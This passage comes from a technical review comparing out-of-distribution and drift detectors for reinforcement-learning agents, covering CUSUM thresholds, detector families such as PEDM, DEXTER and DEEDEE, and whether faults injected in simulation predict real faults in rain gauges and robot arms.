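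That study also found that a simpler way to accumulate evidence, averaging the score over the last 20 steps, raised AUROC by 0.040, about four times the gain from giving the detector the agent's actions. The average responds more slowly to a sudden fault, but it lags a steady ramp by only about ten steps.

### How slow is too slow?

Hong tested 16 speeds of drift. After 300 clean steps, the injector added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings of HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant for up to 700 steps. Hong ran 80 episodes for each combination of speed, robot and detector.

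The share of episodes with an alarm rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a narrow range of drift speeds. This rise occurred between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step in HalfCheetah and between 0.007 and 0.012 per step in Hopper, depending on the detector settings. Larger prediction models were more accurate but left these thresholds almost unchanged.

Hong's interpretation is that the model absorbs slower drift as normal variation, but the episode length could also explain why this drift goes undetected. At 0.0003 per step, the error reaches 0.21 by the end of the 700-step episode. At 0.0001, it would take 2,100 steps to reach the same level, so some of the "undetectable" drifts might be detectable in a longer run.

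Hopper had the opposite problem. At a drift speed of 0.05, the robot fell on average 25 steps after the onset, before any detector raised an alarm. It also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, so the policy was already fragile. Danesh and Fern's suite cannot reveal this kind of failure because it leaves out quick crashes.

Hong also tested an error that rises and falls in a 100-step cycle, one of the few tests of a recurring change. No detector flagged it at any strength. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors cancelling in the prediction error, but the prediction error is squared, so opposite signs do not cancel. The periodic error was also much smaller than the linear drift. At a strength setting of 0.01, it never exceeds 0.01, while the drift reaches 7. A fair comparison would give both the same maximum size.

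### Drift across many episodes

The detector of Nasvytis and colleagues restarts its CUSUM total at zero in every episode. If a worn part raises the score by a constant amount x, the total after T steps is T(x − k), so an alarm requires

x ≥ k + h/T

With a slack of 0.5, a threshold of 5 and 200-step episodes, the smallest shift that a detector can catch if it restarts every episode is 0.525. If the wear levels off at 0.51, the detector never raises an alarm, however many episodes it runs. If the total carried over between episodes, it would grow by 2 per episode and trigger an alarm in the third. With 20-step episodes, the smallest shift that the restarting detector can catch is 0.75.

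One option is to monitor whole episodes. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a sequential test for falling rewards that accounts for dependence between rewards within an episode and controls the false-alarm rate. They suggest that the test can detect drift in any episodic signal, so it could be applied to anomaly scores when rewards are unavailable. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) proposes comparing the sequences of states the agent visits, without estimating transition probabilities.

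Methods that look for abrupt change can miss slow drift even when they compare data across episodes. PPR, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's detector, averages returns over eight episodes and squares the change from one average to the next. If the return suddenly drops by 10, the average changes by 1.25 per episode, and the square is about 1.56. If the same drop is spread over 200 episodes, the average changes by 0.05 per episode, and the square is 0.0025, about 600 times smaller. Their experiments test only sudden shifts.

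In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) ran HalfCheetah agents for 50 episodes and introduced a perturbation at episode 15. Their detector measures how well observations and actions predict what follows, using 300-step windows that continue across episodes. It detected 89.3% of the perturbations, with a median delay of 42 windows, or about two episodes. Reward monitoring detected 44.0%.

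These perturbations were also sudden. Some of the detections may be false alarms, because a detection counts if any of four measures deviates from normal by three standard deviations in any of roughly 700 later windows. Gaussian noise alone would produce about two such deviations per measure. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for false positives on separate clean runs.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested longer sequences with robots that follow written instructions. After 200 normal episodes, conditions changed every 60 episodes. The changes included dimmer light, worn grippers, and a combination of new lighting and new objects. The test therefore covers changes that end and changes that overlap, but the monitor it evaluates predicts whether an episode will fail rather than detecting novelty.

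The monitor refits its last layer after each episode, based on whether the robot succeeded. It ranked failures better than a frozen copy in four of five simulated test suites. On the main suite, AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.736. False alarms stayed near the 10% target except when two changes occurred together. But each change was again sudden, and the scores exclude the first 20 episodes after it, so they do not measure how well the monitor works during the transition.

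The success labels matter for slow drift because a novelty detector that refitted itself to recent unlabelled episodes could learn each small deterioration as normal and never raise an alarm.

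## How the detector families compare

A detector that reads only the current observation cannot check whether the last action had the right effect, and one that scores each step separately can miss a pattern that takes ten steps to appear. Published rankings of detectors disagree partly because detectors use different information, and partly because most rankings come from the developers of the top-ranked detector.

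### Policy and value uncertainty

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each observation by how uncertain the agent's networks are about it. The score is meant to capture *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data rather than from randomness in the environment. The networks should disagree more about situations that were rare in training than about common ones.

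Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro use MC Dropout, MC DropConnect and ensembles to produce several outputs, f₁(x) to f_M(x), from one observation x. The score is the standard deviation of these outputs, which measures how much they disagree. In CartPole, the outputs are estimates of the future reward from each push. In Pendulum, they appear to be the torques the networks would apply.

This calculation does not use the next observation, so a detector of this kind cannot detect a change in physics until the change takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar. If gravity changes but the pole stays in familiar positions, for example, the networks still receive familiar inputs and the score stays normal.

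### Prediction error

Danesh and Fern's detector, RIQN, predicts the next observation from earlier ones. It has a separate recurrent network for each reading in the observation, and each network produces random samples of the next value instead of a single prediction. Five models produce eight samples each, and the score is the average distance between these 40 predictions and the actual reading.

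PEDM, from Haider and colleagues, also receives the agent's action. Each network in its ensemble takes the current observation and action and outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next observation. In the version that Mittag and colleagues use, the score is the squared distance to the *closest* sample from any network:

z_t = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}‖²

The choice between average and minimum distance matters when readings are noisy. Suppose the samples for one reading are −1, 0 and 1. If the actual value is 1, the average distance is 1 but the minimum is 0. If the actual value is 3, the average distance is 3 and the squared minimum is 4. PEDM therefore gives low anomaly scores to values within the range its model predicts and high scores to values outside it.

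*OOD-RL-Bench* also includes an ensemble-disagreement detector. It trains several transition predictors and scores how much their predictions differ, without comparing them with the observed transition. Like the policy-uncertainty detectors, it misses changes in physics.

### Transition estimation with a conformal threshold

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* uses an ensemble of conditional variational autoencoders to learn which next states are likely after each state. These networks compress and reconstruct the next state s₂, given the current state s₁ as a label. The ensemble should reconstruct common transitions well and rare ones badly.

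The ensemble does not take the action as a separate input, because the distribution it learns already reflects the policy's choice in s₁. If an actuator sticks, s₂ becomes an unlikely successor of s₁, and the detector could respond without a log of commands. The method works with any learning algorithm, but a new policy would probably require a new ensemble, since the policy would choose different actions in the same states.

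According to Aljaafari and colleagues, the method then applies conformal prediction to the reconstruction errors. In its standard form, conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Compute the error for each of n held-out nominal transitions.
2. For a new transition, count the held-out errors that are at least as large. Call this number k.
3. Calculate p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if p is no larger than a chosen limit, such as 0.01.

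With 999 held-out transitions and a limit of 0.01, the detector raises an alarm if nine or fewer held-out errors are at least as large as the new one. A new nominal transition has at most a 1% chance of causing an alarm, provided it is interchangeable with the held-out ones. Steps from the same episode tend to resemble each other, so they meet this condition only roughly.

That guarantee limits false alarms regardless of how good the autoencoders are, so a poor ensemble could satisfy it and still miss every fault. Aljaafari and colleagues claim that their simpler detector is at least as accurate, but their tables contain no results for transition estimation, which *OOD-RL-Bench* also omits.

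### Time-series features

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, treats each reading separately. It takes a window of the last ten values and computes 794 statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the autocorrelations. An *isolation forest*, a set of trees that split the data at random values, then scores the window. Unusual windows score higher because it takes fewer splits to isolate them. The final score is the average over all readings.

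DEEDEE, from Aljaafari and colleagues, keeps the isolation forests but replaces the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how close the latest value x_w is to the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x_w − x_i)²

The constant s should have no effect, because multiplying a feature by a constant does not change how an isolation forest separates its values. That leaves σ to tune. A small σ makes k drop almost to zero after a slight movement, while a large σ makes k nearly constant.

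Neither detector receives the action. Averaging over readings can also hide a fault in one sensor. In a robot with 28 readings, like Ant, a rise of 0.28 in one forest's score raises the average by only 0.01. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge this risk and have not yet tested DEEDEE in high-dimensional tasks.

### Density, distance and reconstruction

The remaining detectors measure how typical an observation is. The kernel density detector estimates the probability density p̂(x) from nominal data and uses −log p̂(x) as its score. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from the nominal average, accounting for correlations. An autoencoder is trained to compress and reconstruct nominal data, and its score is the squared reconstruction error.

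These methods can give different results for the same reading. Suppose a lander's leg-contact flag is 0 on half of the nominal steps and 1 on the other half. A faulty value of 0.5 equals the average, so the Mahalanobis distance for that flag is zero. The density detector could catch the fault because no nominal step has a value near 0.5. But density estimates become less reliable as the number of readings per step grows, and an autoencoder can miss abnormal inputs because it sometimes reconstructs them very well.

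### The 2021 results

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro rate the ensemble best on CartPole, although its best score (0.993) was practically the same as MC DropConnect's (0.992). On Pendulum the ensemble came last:

| Method | Version with its best result | Best trial | Mean of five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC Dropout | Gravity 50 | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| MC DropConnect | Pole length 5 | 0.726 | 0.636 |
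| Ensemble | Pole length 0.1 | 0.619 | about 0.60 |

MC Dropout leads on the high-gravity version because of two trials, which scored 0.726 and 0.727. The other three scored between 0.610 and 0.626, close to the ensemble. MC Dropout's result for a heavier pole is more convincing, with a mean of 0.684 and no trial below 0.642.

The reversal between the two tasks may have more to do with the agents than with the detectors. The CartPole agent estimates the value of each action, whereas the Pendulum agent outputs a torque within a fixed limit. If every network in the ensemble outputs the maximum torque, their disagreement is zero no matter how unusual the state is. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also noticed that scores were lower with the Pendulum agent's algorithm, but they call for more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

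Danesh and Fern compared four prediction models. The averages below cover six of their seven tasks, leaving out Walker2D because its printed sensor scores appear to be in the wrong order.

| Model | Sensor faults | Dynamics changes |
|---|---|---|
| RIQN | 0.995 | 0.823 |
| RIQN with averaged samples | 0.975 | 0.826 |
| Recurrent network with a single prediction | 0.970 | 0.781 |
| Random forest | 0.819 | 0.772 |

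On average, every model detected sensor faults more easily than dynamics changes. The random forest was an exception in Acrobot, where it scored 0.792 on sensor faults and 0.808 on dynamics changes, although Danesh and Fern write that the pattern holds for each model in each task.

The two versions of RIQN give an idea of how much chance affects these scores. Averaging the samples changes the input to the next prediction, so it should make no difference here, where the model predicts only one step ahead. Yet the versions' scores differ by about 0.10 on LunarLander's sensor faults and 0.05 on Hopper's dynamics changes. Unless the table mixes up its settings, these gaps reflect differences between runs.

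RIQN probably does detect dynamics changes better than the single-prediction network. Its lead is only about 0.04, which would mean little in one task, but plain RIQN led in all seven tasks and the averaged version led in six. The random forest also beat the single-prediction network on dynamics changes in five of the seven tasks, even though it has no recurrent memory.

Danesh and Fern tested the effect of memory more directly by replacing RIQN's recurrent part with a fixed window of past observations. This change lowered AUROC from 0.890 to 0.783 in Acrobot and from 0.865 to 0.798 in Ant. Using one model instead of five lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the task. All the models tested belong to the prediction-error family, so the results do not show whether RIQN is better than a density or uncertainty detector.

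### PEDM and the agent's action

Haider and colleagues compared PEDM with RIQN and other detectors in 2023. According to Nasvytis and colleagues' summary of the results, PEDM performed best on almost all of the new tasks with changed dynamics, where RIQN did much worse. PEDM and RIQN tied on Danesh and Fern's tasks.

The tie was almost inevitable because Haider and colleagues used those tasks to test observation faults, on which RIQN already scored close to 1.

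PEDM's advantage on the new tasks may come from its extra input, the action chosen by the policy. Three of the five perturbations alter the action after the policy has chosen it. PEDM can compare the chosen action's expected effect with the actual one, whereas RIQN has to infer the chosen action from past observations. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that input, because the two detectors also use different networks and scores.

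### Why the ranking reversed in 2024

Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM against DEXTER on their own correlated noise and on Haider and colleagues' perturbations. The table shows their results averaged within each group.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise with no task | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Noise in observations, CartPole | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Noise in observations, Acrobot | 0.53 | 0.88 |
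| Noise in observations, Reacher | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Noise in states, CartPole | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Noise in states, Reacher | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Minor dynamics changes, CartPole | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Severe dynamics changes, CartPole | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Minor dynamics changes, Reacher | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Severe dynamics changes, Reacher | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The pure-noise result is the strongest evidence for DEXTER. When the noise becomes correlated, its individual values look the same as before, so the distance to PEDM's closest sample stays about the same. DEXTER's statistics include autocorrelation, which does change. No landing or other event could make later steps look different, so DEXTER's score must come from the noise.

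PEDM responded to one-step noise in Reacher's observations, but the reason is unclear. If each noise value resembles the last, a model that predicts from the last reading should make smaller errors. The reported AUROC would still be high, because it also counts falling scores as detections. But PEDM with CUSUM, which raises an alarm only when errors grow, responded after about 20 steps. The errors therefore seem to have grown, which equally strong noise should not cause.

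The comparison also included two general changepoint detectors from statistics. One of them, OCD, averaged 0.73 on noisy observations in CartPole and Acrobot, compared with 0.55 for PEDM. OCD's higher score may not mean much. If the experimenters treated every step after an alarm as abnormal and the perturbation started at a random step, an alarm that always came halfway through the episode would score between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on whether they pooled the episodes. In Reacher, both changepoint detectors nearly always raised an alarm within the first few steps and scored close to 0.5.

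The dynamics results reverse the ranking. In CartPole, for example, DEXTER led on slightly scaled actions and PEDM on severely scaled ones. Nasvytis and colleagues say they expected this because DEXTER needs a longer window, but the window can explain only a small part of the gap. With about 100 perturbed steps per episode, a detector that performed at chance for the first nine and perfectly afterwards would still have an AUROC of about 0.95. A slow response also does not explain why DEXTER scored lower on the severe change than on the minor one.

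A more likely explanation is that DEXTER's anomaly score changes as a normal episode progresses. Its ten AUROC values for minor perturbations all fall between 0.71 and 0.76, although they cover two tasks and five kinds of change, and its alarm times were similarly uniform. If the perturbations had almost no effect, DEXTER would be distinguishing early steps from late ones, which would give similar results each time. A severe perturbation could then lower AUROC by pushing the anomaly scores in the opposite direction. A null baseline like the one in *OOD-RL-Bench* could test this.

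DEXTER's advantage on minor changes is therefore weak evidence that it is more sensitive. PEDM's results were much stronger on severe changes. In CartPole, it scored at least 0.90 on all five kinds of severe change and mostly far lower on the minor versions. It missed one severe change, the altered body mass in Reacher, where it scored only 0.56.

### DEEDEE's claims of accuracy and speed

Aljaafari and colleagues report in October 2025 that DEEDEE is about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong earlier detectors and needs about 600 times less computation. The "accuracy" is AUROC. Averaging the scores in their tables gives:

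| Tests | Number of scores | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE | DEEDEE with the mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | 12 | 0.622 | 0.806 | 0.855 | 0.778 |
| Correlated noise in states | 12 | 0.569 | 0.697 | 0.791 | 0.741 |
| Haider and colleagues' perturbations | 20 | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.722 |
| All | 44 | 0.668 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.742 |

DEEDEE's 5-point gain over DEXTER applies to noise in observations. The gain is larger for noise in states, but DEEDEE does worse on Haider and colleagues' perturbations. Over all 44 scores, it leads DEXTER by 2.6 points. Its overall lead over PEDM is nearly 13 points, almost all of it from correlated noise.

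Most of DEEDEE's gain over DEXTER comes from Reacher, where it leads by 8 points on noisy observations and by 17 on noisy states. In CartPole, it leads by less than 2 points on both. Aljaafari and colleagues leave out Acrobot, where DEXTER had scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on medium and strong noise. They also leave out Haider and colleagues' perturbations of CartPole, on which PEDM had its best results in the earlier study.

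The comparison has other weaknesses. For correlated noise, the scores of all the older detectors match those reported by Nasvytis and colleagues to two decimals, so they were probably copied instead of measured again. If so, DEEDEE was tested on different episodes from the older detectors, and perhaps on different trained policies. DEXTER's scores for changed body mass in Reacher also seem to have been copied incorrectly. They are 0.85 and 0.88, the same as its Pusher scores, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues had reported 0.71 and 0.73. With the original figures, DEEDEE's overall lead would rise to 3.3 points.

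Aljaafari and colleagues tuned σ on 100 validation episodes, and it is unclear whether those included perturbations. Choosing the σ with the best AUROC would require perturbed steps, which the other detectors do not get, and such tuning could easily produce a gain of a few points.

DEEDEE is reported to have beaten PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but the accompanying table shows 11 wins. PEDM scored higher in Reacher under strong one-step noise, 0.87 to 0.82.

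The claim about computation relies on training time. Fitting to 45 Pusher episodes took DEEDEE 2.17 seconds, DEXTER 20 minutes and PEDM 4 minutes, so DEEDEE was about 550 times faster than DEXTER but only about 110 times faster than PEDM. The claim also covers the number of arithmetic operations, but the paper reports no measurements of that or of the time needed to score a step. Scoring speed matters more on a working robot, because fitting happens only once. Two statistics should be much quicker to compute than 794, but how much quicker is unknown.

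DEEDEE's results on Haider and colleagues' perturbations, like DEXTER's, raise doubt about whether the detector responds to the perturbations. In seven of the ten pairs, its scores for the minor and severe versions are identical to two decimals. A detector that responded to the perturbations would be unlikely to score the same on a 1% change and a much larger one. In Pusher, nine of its ten scores lie between 0.83 and 0.85, and a detector could score 0.83 over pooled episodes just by counting steps.

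The correlated-noise results have less of this problem because they vary with the type and strength of the noise. When correlated noise was added to the states, the ten-step mean alone scored 0.741, compared with 0.697 for DEXTER's 794 statistics. More features evidently do not guarantee better detection, perhaps because random trees make many of their splits on features that did not change.

### Eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench

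*OOD-RL-Bench* tests several detector families on the same trajectories and corrects for each step's position in the episode. The table lists the best detector for each perturbation.

| Perturbation | Best detector | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Dropout | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Values shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
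| Sudden shift in readings | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Scaled movements | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Gradual scaling | PEDM | 0.869 |

PEDM has the highest average over all nine perturbations (0.874), followed by the time-series detector (0.839). The whole difference comes from observation delay and the main-engine perturbation, where the time-series detector scores 0.533 and 0.489. On the other seven perturbations, both detectors average 0.933.

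Mittag and colleagues conclude that a detector that is reliable for one type of anomaly will be insensitive to another. Their results support this less strongly than one might expect, because PEDM still averages about 0.95 on the five perturbations where another detector wins. If an operator could pick the best of the eight detectors for each perturbation, the average would be 0.893, only 0.019 higher than with PEDM alone. PEDM's late alarms are a better reason to add a second detector than its ranking scores are.

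Nasvytis and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches. The drawback is that an alarm from either detector would interrupt the agent, so both would need higher thresholds than they would alone to keep the same overall false-alarm rate.

The ensemble-disagreement detector averages 0.720, well below PEDM, although both use ensembles of transition models. This may be because only PEDM's score compares predictions with the next observation, but the models may also differ in other ways.

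Mittag and colleagues expected Mahalanobis distance to do well when a perturbation displaced the observations, and it scored 0.981 on the sudden shift. But its average was only 0.649, and the time-series detector beat it on noise and dropout. The autoencoder did not score highest on any perturbation.

All these results come from one LunarLander policy, with 20 episodes per perturbation. The detectors' starting weights also come from a single seed, so the results do not show how much a score would change after refitting. The change could be large, judging by how much MC DropConnect's CartPole scores varied between trials. The small gap between PEDM and the time-series detector could disappear or reverse with another policy or seed. The detectors are Mittag and colleagues' own reference versions. Their time-series detector is not DEXTER, so its scores are not evidence for or against the 2024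 results.

### Which findings recur

The most consistent finding is that large sensor faults are easy to detect. RIQN scored 0.995 on Danesh and Fern's live faults, and the time-series detector scored at least 0.998 on noise and dropout in recorded LunarLander flights. The tasks, detectors and scoring methods were all different, so the finding does not depend on one group's choices. Some sensor faults, such as observation delay, are harder to detect.

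Studies by three groups also found that PEDM performs well on severe dynamics changes. The result from Nasvytis and colleagues is especially persuasive because it favored PEDM over the detector they were proposing. Mittag and colleagues had no detector of their own in *OOD-RL-Bench*, and PEDM led there too, although its AUROC fell to 0.608 when the perturbation was weak. The finding is also limited by the main-engine perturbation, where PEDM was the best detector but scored only 0.636.

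There is good evidence that a window of observations helps when the order of the values changes. DEXTER detected correlation in pure noise, and the time-series detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* almost perfectly detected values shuffled in time. It is much less certain which statistics to use, because DEEDEE's simple mean performed so well.

Other rankings have held up less well. RIQN, PEDM, DEXTER and DEEDEE each had the best overall results in the study that introduced it, the first three on tests that their own developers had designed. RIQN then fell behind PEDM on the next suite, and PEDM was near chance on much of the noise in the suite after that. People tend to design a detector for a weakness they have noticed and then build a test that exposes it, so this pattern need not mean that anyone chose the tests unfairly. But the resulting ranking is little guide to how well the detectors find faults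 that nobody had in mind.

It is still unclear whether ensembles or dropout work better, because the result differed between CartPole and Pendulum, which also used different learning algorithms. DEXTER's lead on minor dynamics changes and DEEDEE's small overall lead over DEXTER also remain uncertain until someone repeats the tests with matched clean episodes and the same tuning for every detector.

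## Do injected perturbations predict performance on real changes?

The detector rankings so far come from faults that researchers wrote into simulators. An operator who uses them to choose a detector for worn joints or dirty lenses has to assume that the same ranking would hold for those faults. None of the five suites tests this assumption, because all of them run only in simulation. Nasvytis and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and name sim-to-real tests as future work.

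### Why researchers inject faults

Real faults often have no known starting time. For example, dust or debris can block a rain gauge, which then reports zero. Zero is also the most common correct reading in most places, so when a gauge clogs in the dry season, its readings don't change until the next rain. A technician who later finds the blockage cannot tell when it began, so researchers cannot measure the detection delay. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, inserted artificial blockages into real rainfall records, which gave every fault an exact starting date.

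Injection also provides enough faults to test a detector. Mittag and colleagues use 20 episodes for each of nine perturbations, or 180 in total. If one real episode in 1,000 contained a fault, collecting 180 faulty episodes would take about 180,000 episodes, and the faults would not divide evenly into nine types. Some of the most important faults might not occur at all.

Testing a severe motor fault on a real robot could damage the robot or injure someone, whereas a simulated lander can crash harmlessly. The experimenter can also rerun a simulated flight with the same random seed and no fault, which is impossible with a real flight.

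Finally, injection can isolate a single cause. The correlated-noise tests, for example, change how noise values relate over time and are meant to keep the noise equally strong. A real smudge on a lens changes sharpness, brightness and correlation together, so we couldn't tell from an alarm which change the detector had responded to.

### What injected faults leave out

Real changes can coincide, but the suites test one at a time. In simulations by Jadhav and colleagues, a robot arm failed on one set of tasks in 17% of normal episodes, 42% of episodes with dim light and 39% of episodes with recoloured objects. With both changes together, it failed in 77%. If each change had reduced the chance of success independently, the combined failure rate would have been about 57%.

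The failure monitor raised false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful episodes overall, but on 19% to 37% when lighting and objects changed together. Testing each change separately would not have predicted the extra failures or the extra false alarms.

Injected faults also last until the episode ends, so a slow detector keeps receiving evidence of them. A real gust of wind might last 20 steps. The time-series detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* took 27 steps on average to respond to scaled movements, so with a similar delay it would often respond after the gust had passed.

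Researchers choose the form and size of each fault, so two faults with the same name can have very different effects. When Jadhav and colleagues dimmed the lights to a quarter of their normal brightness, the robot arm failed in 42% of episodes. On the same nine or so tasks, it failed in only 14% of episodes under the lighting changes from LIBERO-Plus, an existing set of perturbations, which is about the same as with normal lighting.

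The chosen form can also affect how the detectors work. In Tematelewo's comparison of existing detectors, every blockage is complete, so the gauge reports zero from the onset to the end of the year. Three of the four detectors count the days on which the gauge's reading looks suspicious compared with nearby readings, and reset the count whenever the gauge reports rain. A partly blocked gauge might report 4 millimetres when its neighbours report 20. It would reset the count on every rainy day, so a detector that requires several suspicious days in a row might never raise an alarm, and the test with complete blockages cannot reveal this weakness.

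Perhaps the most serious omission is harmless variation. Mittag and colleagues fit their detectors on 30 flights by one policy in one unaltered simulator. A delivery robot carries different loads over different floors while its battery runs down, and none of these changes necessarily warrants an alarm. The other omissions affect results only on the rare episodes that contain a fault, but leaving out harmless variation can make the measured false-alarm rate too low on all the other episodes.

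Using real background data helps only if researchers keep its irregularities. Tematelewo's African data come from TAHMO, a network of more than 700 weather stations. The test uses 23 stations in Kenya, because only those had records complete enough for every detector. The researchers also removed readings that network managers had confirmed as faulty. Removing them makes the labels more reliable, but the test then excludes the real faults and many of the gaps that a deployed detector must handle.

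### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct test would rank the same detectors on injected and real changes for the same agent. The experimenter would freeze one policy, fit several detectors on its ordinary runs, and set their thresholds to give equal false-alarm rates. One set of test runs would contain injected faults, and the other faults that arose during use.

The injected and real sets should contain similar faults. If the injected faults were mostly noisy sensors and the real ones mostly worn motors, the rankings could differ because of the mix of faults rather than because injection was unrealistic. It would be better to compare each type of fault separately, such as injected frozen readings with real frozen readings.

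The comparison would also need a reasonable number of detectors. With only three, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six.

An intermediate option is to cause faults physically, for example by strapping a weight to a robot or smearing its camera. The researcher then knows when the fault starts, and the robot's response includes effects that a simulator might omit. But the researcher still chooses the fault, and it still starts suddenly.

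Experimenters can also arrange recordings of real novelty in a chosen order. Tematelewo and co-workers do this in Novel-SS, a collection of 163,560 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park. In each trial, a vision system receives 500 photographs without novelty, then 1,500 photographs, a fixed share of which contain novelty, such as a new species, a new behaviour or unfamiliar weather. The novelty is real, but the experimenters know where it begins. Novel-SS is limited as a test for reinforcement learning because no agent acts on the photographs, so a mistake cannot change what the next one shows. Each trial also contains only one type of novelty.

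Real recordings can also have the run-to-failure bias found in ordinary time-series data, so a real test set would still need matched clean runs or another way to separate the effect of the fault from the effect of time.

### The same simulated fault in two real networks

Tematelewo's experiments test the same injected fault in real data from two networks, but do not compare injected faults with real ones. The data come from the Kenyan part of TAHMO and from 81 stations of the Oklahoma Mesonet, which is well maintained. In both, the detectors check whether a gauge reports less rain than expected from the other stations' readings.

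The four existing detectors estimate the expected rain differently. One takes the median of the neighbouring gauges, and another takes an average weighted towards nearby stations. A third, a joint Gaussian model, uses the correlations among all stations. The fourth, the conditional mixture model (CMM), predicts rain from up to five of the nearest stations.

The table gives the shortest average delay in days for independently blocked gauges. It includes only settings that missed at most 5% of the blockages and for which at most 20% of alarms were false. A dash means that no setting met both limits.

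| Network | Gauges blocked | Median | Weighted average | Joint Gaussian | CMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 5% | 50 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Oklahoma | 10% | 55 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Oklahoma | 15% | 55 | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Oklahoma | 20% | 55 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Kenya | 5% | 130 | 70 | 75 | 20 |
| Kenya | 10% | 160 | 70 | 112 | 50 |
| Kenya | 15% | – | 34 | – | 25 |
| Kenya | 20% | – | 60 | 62 | 30 |

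The fault is identical in both networks, but the delays in Kenya are two to eleven times as long. Tematelewo suggests that Oklahoma is easier because it has more stations, spread more evenly, and gets more frequent and widespread rain. A delay measured in Oklahoma would therefore be a poor estimate for Kenya even if the simulated blockages were perfectly realistic.

Part of the ranking is the same in Oklahoma and Kenya. CMM is first or tied for first in six of the eight rows and second in the other two, while the median is always last. The joint Gaussian model is less consistent. With 10% of the gauges blocked, it is the fastest detector in Oklahoma but takes more than twice as long as CMM in Kenya.

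The Kenyan results are probably noisy. Five percent of 23 stations is about one gauge, so even with 20 repetitions, each average covers only about 20 blockages. This may be why CMM appears to take 50 days when 10% of the gauges are blocked but only 25 when 15% are.

A sandstorm can block several neighbouring gauges at once, so Tematelewo also simulated clusters of blockages. Inside the Oklahoma network, CMM met the limits for clusters of up to five gauges, with delays of 37 to 50 days, but no setting met them for clusters of six, seven or eight.

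This is probably because CMM uses at most five neighbours. In a cluster of six, a gauge and all five of its neighbours can be blocked, so they all report zero, as they would on a dry day. One of Tematelewo's new detectors gives less weight to gauges that already look faulty, so more of the prediction comes from stations outside the cluster. It detected clusters of the three larger sizes in 42 to 48 days.

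An operator would therefore choose CMM based on a benchmark with only independent blockages, but reject it based on one with large clusters. To decide which benchmark to use, the operator needs to know how often real blockages occur in clusters.

TAHMO has used CMM since 2019. Tematelewo reports that in practice it tends to produce too many false positives and cannot check a station if one of that station's chosen neighbours fails to report, which stops more than half of the station models from running on a typical day. The table doesn't reflect these problems, because the tests used stations with relatively complete records. The deployed version also raises an alarm after a single suspicious day, whereas the tests considered up to seven.

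The simulations still suggest that it would be useful to require four suspicious days instead of one before raising an alarm. With 5% of the gauges blocked, this would reduce the share of false alarms to about 15%, with a delay of 25 to 30 days, compared with about 90 days for TAHMO's existing check against satellite data. The exact numbers may not hold across the whole network, but the advice to wait for more evidence is more likely to, because isolated local showers are less likely to cause four suspicious days than one.

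### Simulated drifts and recorded runs of real robots

Jadhav and colleagues come closer to the required comparison because they test some of the same monitors in simulation and on real robots. The robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitors predict failure, so their AUROC measures how often a failed episode gets a higher score than a successful one.

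The real data consist of 434 recorded runs of small robot arms controlled by four such models. The researchers joined runs of one task to runs of another, so that each sequence contained an unannounced switch. They recovered the models' internal features by feeding the recorded observations back through the model that had controlled the arm. They used a task only if the recomputed actions closely matched the recorded ones.

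The table compares three monitors. The frozen monitor never changes after its initial training. The resetting monitor retrains on recent episodes when a statistical test detects drift. The updating monitor refits its last layer after every episode.

| Test | Frozen | Resetting | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| Simulation: ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
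| Simulation: LIBERO-Plus perturbations | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| Simulation: spatial tasks, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| Simulation: spatial tasks, another policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |
| Real arm: SmolVLA | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.656 |
| Real arm: π0.5 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.616 |
| Real arm: π0 | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.688 |
| Real arm: MolmoAct 2 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.666 |

The updating monitor leads in four of the five simulated tests and all four real ones. Its advantage over the frozen monitor is 0.06 to 0.16 on the real arms, compared with at most 0.05 in simulation. This supports the idea that a ranking can carry over from simulation even when the size of the difference does not.

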